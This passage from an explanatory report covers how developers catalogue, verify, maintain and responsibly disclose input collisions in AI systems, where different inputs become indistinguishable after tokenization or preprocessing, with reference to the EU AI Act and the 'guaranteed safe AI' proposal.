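None of these duties applies yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will apply to uses such as hiring and law enforcement from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The law firm Cooley reports that the EU postponed the rules in July 2026 mainly because the technical standards were not ready.

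The Commission says in its *General FAQ* that it has asked for European standards on accuracy and robustness. Work on both began only on 4 August 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN. The transparency standard was also still in development in July, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). Developers therefore cannot yet look to these standards for a way to test for collisions.

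The transition rules could also discourage repairs. Cooley explains that a type of system on the market before its deadline can stay on sale without meeting the new duties, as long as its design does not change significantly. A provider might therefore add a restriction to the manual instead of redesigning the part that causes a collision.

### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed an approach they called "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how a system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

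This approach would capture the laboratory collision if the world model included the number of cells each protocol calls for. A sound verifier then could not prove that the robot always dispenses the right number of cells. If the specification allowed some failures, the verifier could not prove a failure rate below the error floor.

But if the world model described each protocol by its normalized text, it would treat the two protocols as the same object. The verifier could then approve a system that ruins experiments. The world model therefore has to describe inputs as they are before the system's first stage processes them. This research proposal places no duty on developers, but the same mistake can occur in any specification that defines inputs by what the model receives.

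### How complete a catalogue can be

A catalogue covers only the distinctions someone thought to require. A hospital might list doses and units but forget that its tokenizer strips accents, so patients named Muñoz and Munoz have the same surname in the model's input. Even for listed distinctions, no known practical method finds every collision in a large trained network, as the hardness result for a single ReLU layer suggests. Readers of a long catalogue may also wrongly assume that the system can distinguish any pair that isn't listed.

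A good rule describing which inputs collide stays useful when the list of requirements grows. Once the hospital notices the problem with surnames, it does not need a new search, because the two names already fall under the rule "texts that differ only in accents".

An entry for a proved architectural collision also stays valid when the model is retrained, as long as the design stays the same. Tests of learned invariances have to be repeated after each retraining, so a company that retrains its model every week also has to repeat the tests every week.

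A developer can roughly estimate how many required distinctions are missing by having two teams list them independently. Suppose one team finds 20 distinctions, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's distinctions, so its 15 may be about half of all that exist, which suggests a total of about 30. Together the teams found 25, so about five may be missing. The true number is probably higher, because people with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

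The developer should state how complete the catalogue is for each stage. For example, it might be complete for a byte-level tokenizer proven injective, but cover only 3,000 sampled pairs for the image encoder.

### Keeping the catalogue up to date

Different updates affect different entries.

| Change | What to check again | What usually still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the same design | Learned invariances, near-collisions, search results | Architectural collisions |
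| New tokenizer or normalization | Text entries from this stage onwards | Entries for text extraction |
| New server software or numerical precision | Normalization, truncation, rounding | Proofs about parts that did not change |
| New resizing software or image size | Entries for resizing and for the image encoder | Text entries |
| Extra input or side path | Collisions that the new information might resolve | Collisions between inputs that also match in the new information |
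| New use of the same system | Required distinctions, costs, responses | The collision rules |

Developers can also run the example pairs as automatic tests before each release. If a pair no longer collides, the developer should find out why. A repair may have worked, or someone may have changed a setting without realizing that it affected the catalogue.

EASA asks developers to record data during use, partly to confirm that a design's assumptions still hold. For collisions, these records need to include the original input. If the laboratory stores only normalized text, both protocols are recorded as "105 cells", and someone investigating a ruined experiment cannot tell which one the user sent.

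### Whether to publish the catalogue

Customers need to know about collisions to avoid them. Publishing collisions also helps other developers, because many products use the same tokenizers and image encoders. Keeping architectural collisions secret often gives little protection, since attackers can work them out from public configuration files and research papers.

Finding a learned collision may take an expert and a lot of computing time, but once a working pair is public, anyone can use it. A collision that adds almost nothing to the error floor in ordinary use can then become harmful. Before publishing, the developer should choose a response that would still work if attackers used the collision as often as they could.

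One compromise is to publish the rule and the restrictions on use immediately, but hold back the working files for a fixed period while customers install a repair. Regulators and customers' security teams can receive the full entry earlier. Software companies often handle security flaws similarly. If no repair is possible, the delay gives customers time to add an upstream check or stop the affected use.

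Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, Article 13 will require a provider to tell its customers about the circumstances in which a known collision affects expected accuracy. The provider can usually describe these circumstances without supplying a ready-made attack.

### Judging whether the work is done

A reviewer can check the work against these criteria:

1. Each serious harm on the developer's list leads to at least one required distinction, or the developer has explained why it does not.
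2. Each stage, from the original file to the final action, has entries, a proof that it has no collisions, or a report of the search.
3. Another person can run each example pair from the original files and get the recorded result.
4. The search methods found a collision that someone planted as a test.
5. Each harmful entry has a response, and tests of both inputs in the pair show that it works.
6. Someone with authority over the system has accepted the remaining risk against a limit they set before testing. ISO calls this an acceptance criterion and gives a maximum number of incidents per hour as one example.
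7. Each update triggers a new check of the entries it could affect.

The reviewer should also test whether the catalogue predicts the system's behaviour. People who did not work on the catalogue write new pairs of inputs that need different treatment, and the reviewer uses the catalogue to predict which pairs the system cannot tell apart. The developer then runs all the pairs through the system. An unpredicted collision means that an entry is missing, and a predicted collision that does not occur means that an entry is wrong or out of date. If the predictions are correct for 60 randomly chosen pairs, the reviewer can be 95 per cent confident that the catalogue's error rate for pairs of that kind is below about 5 per cent.
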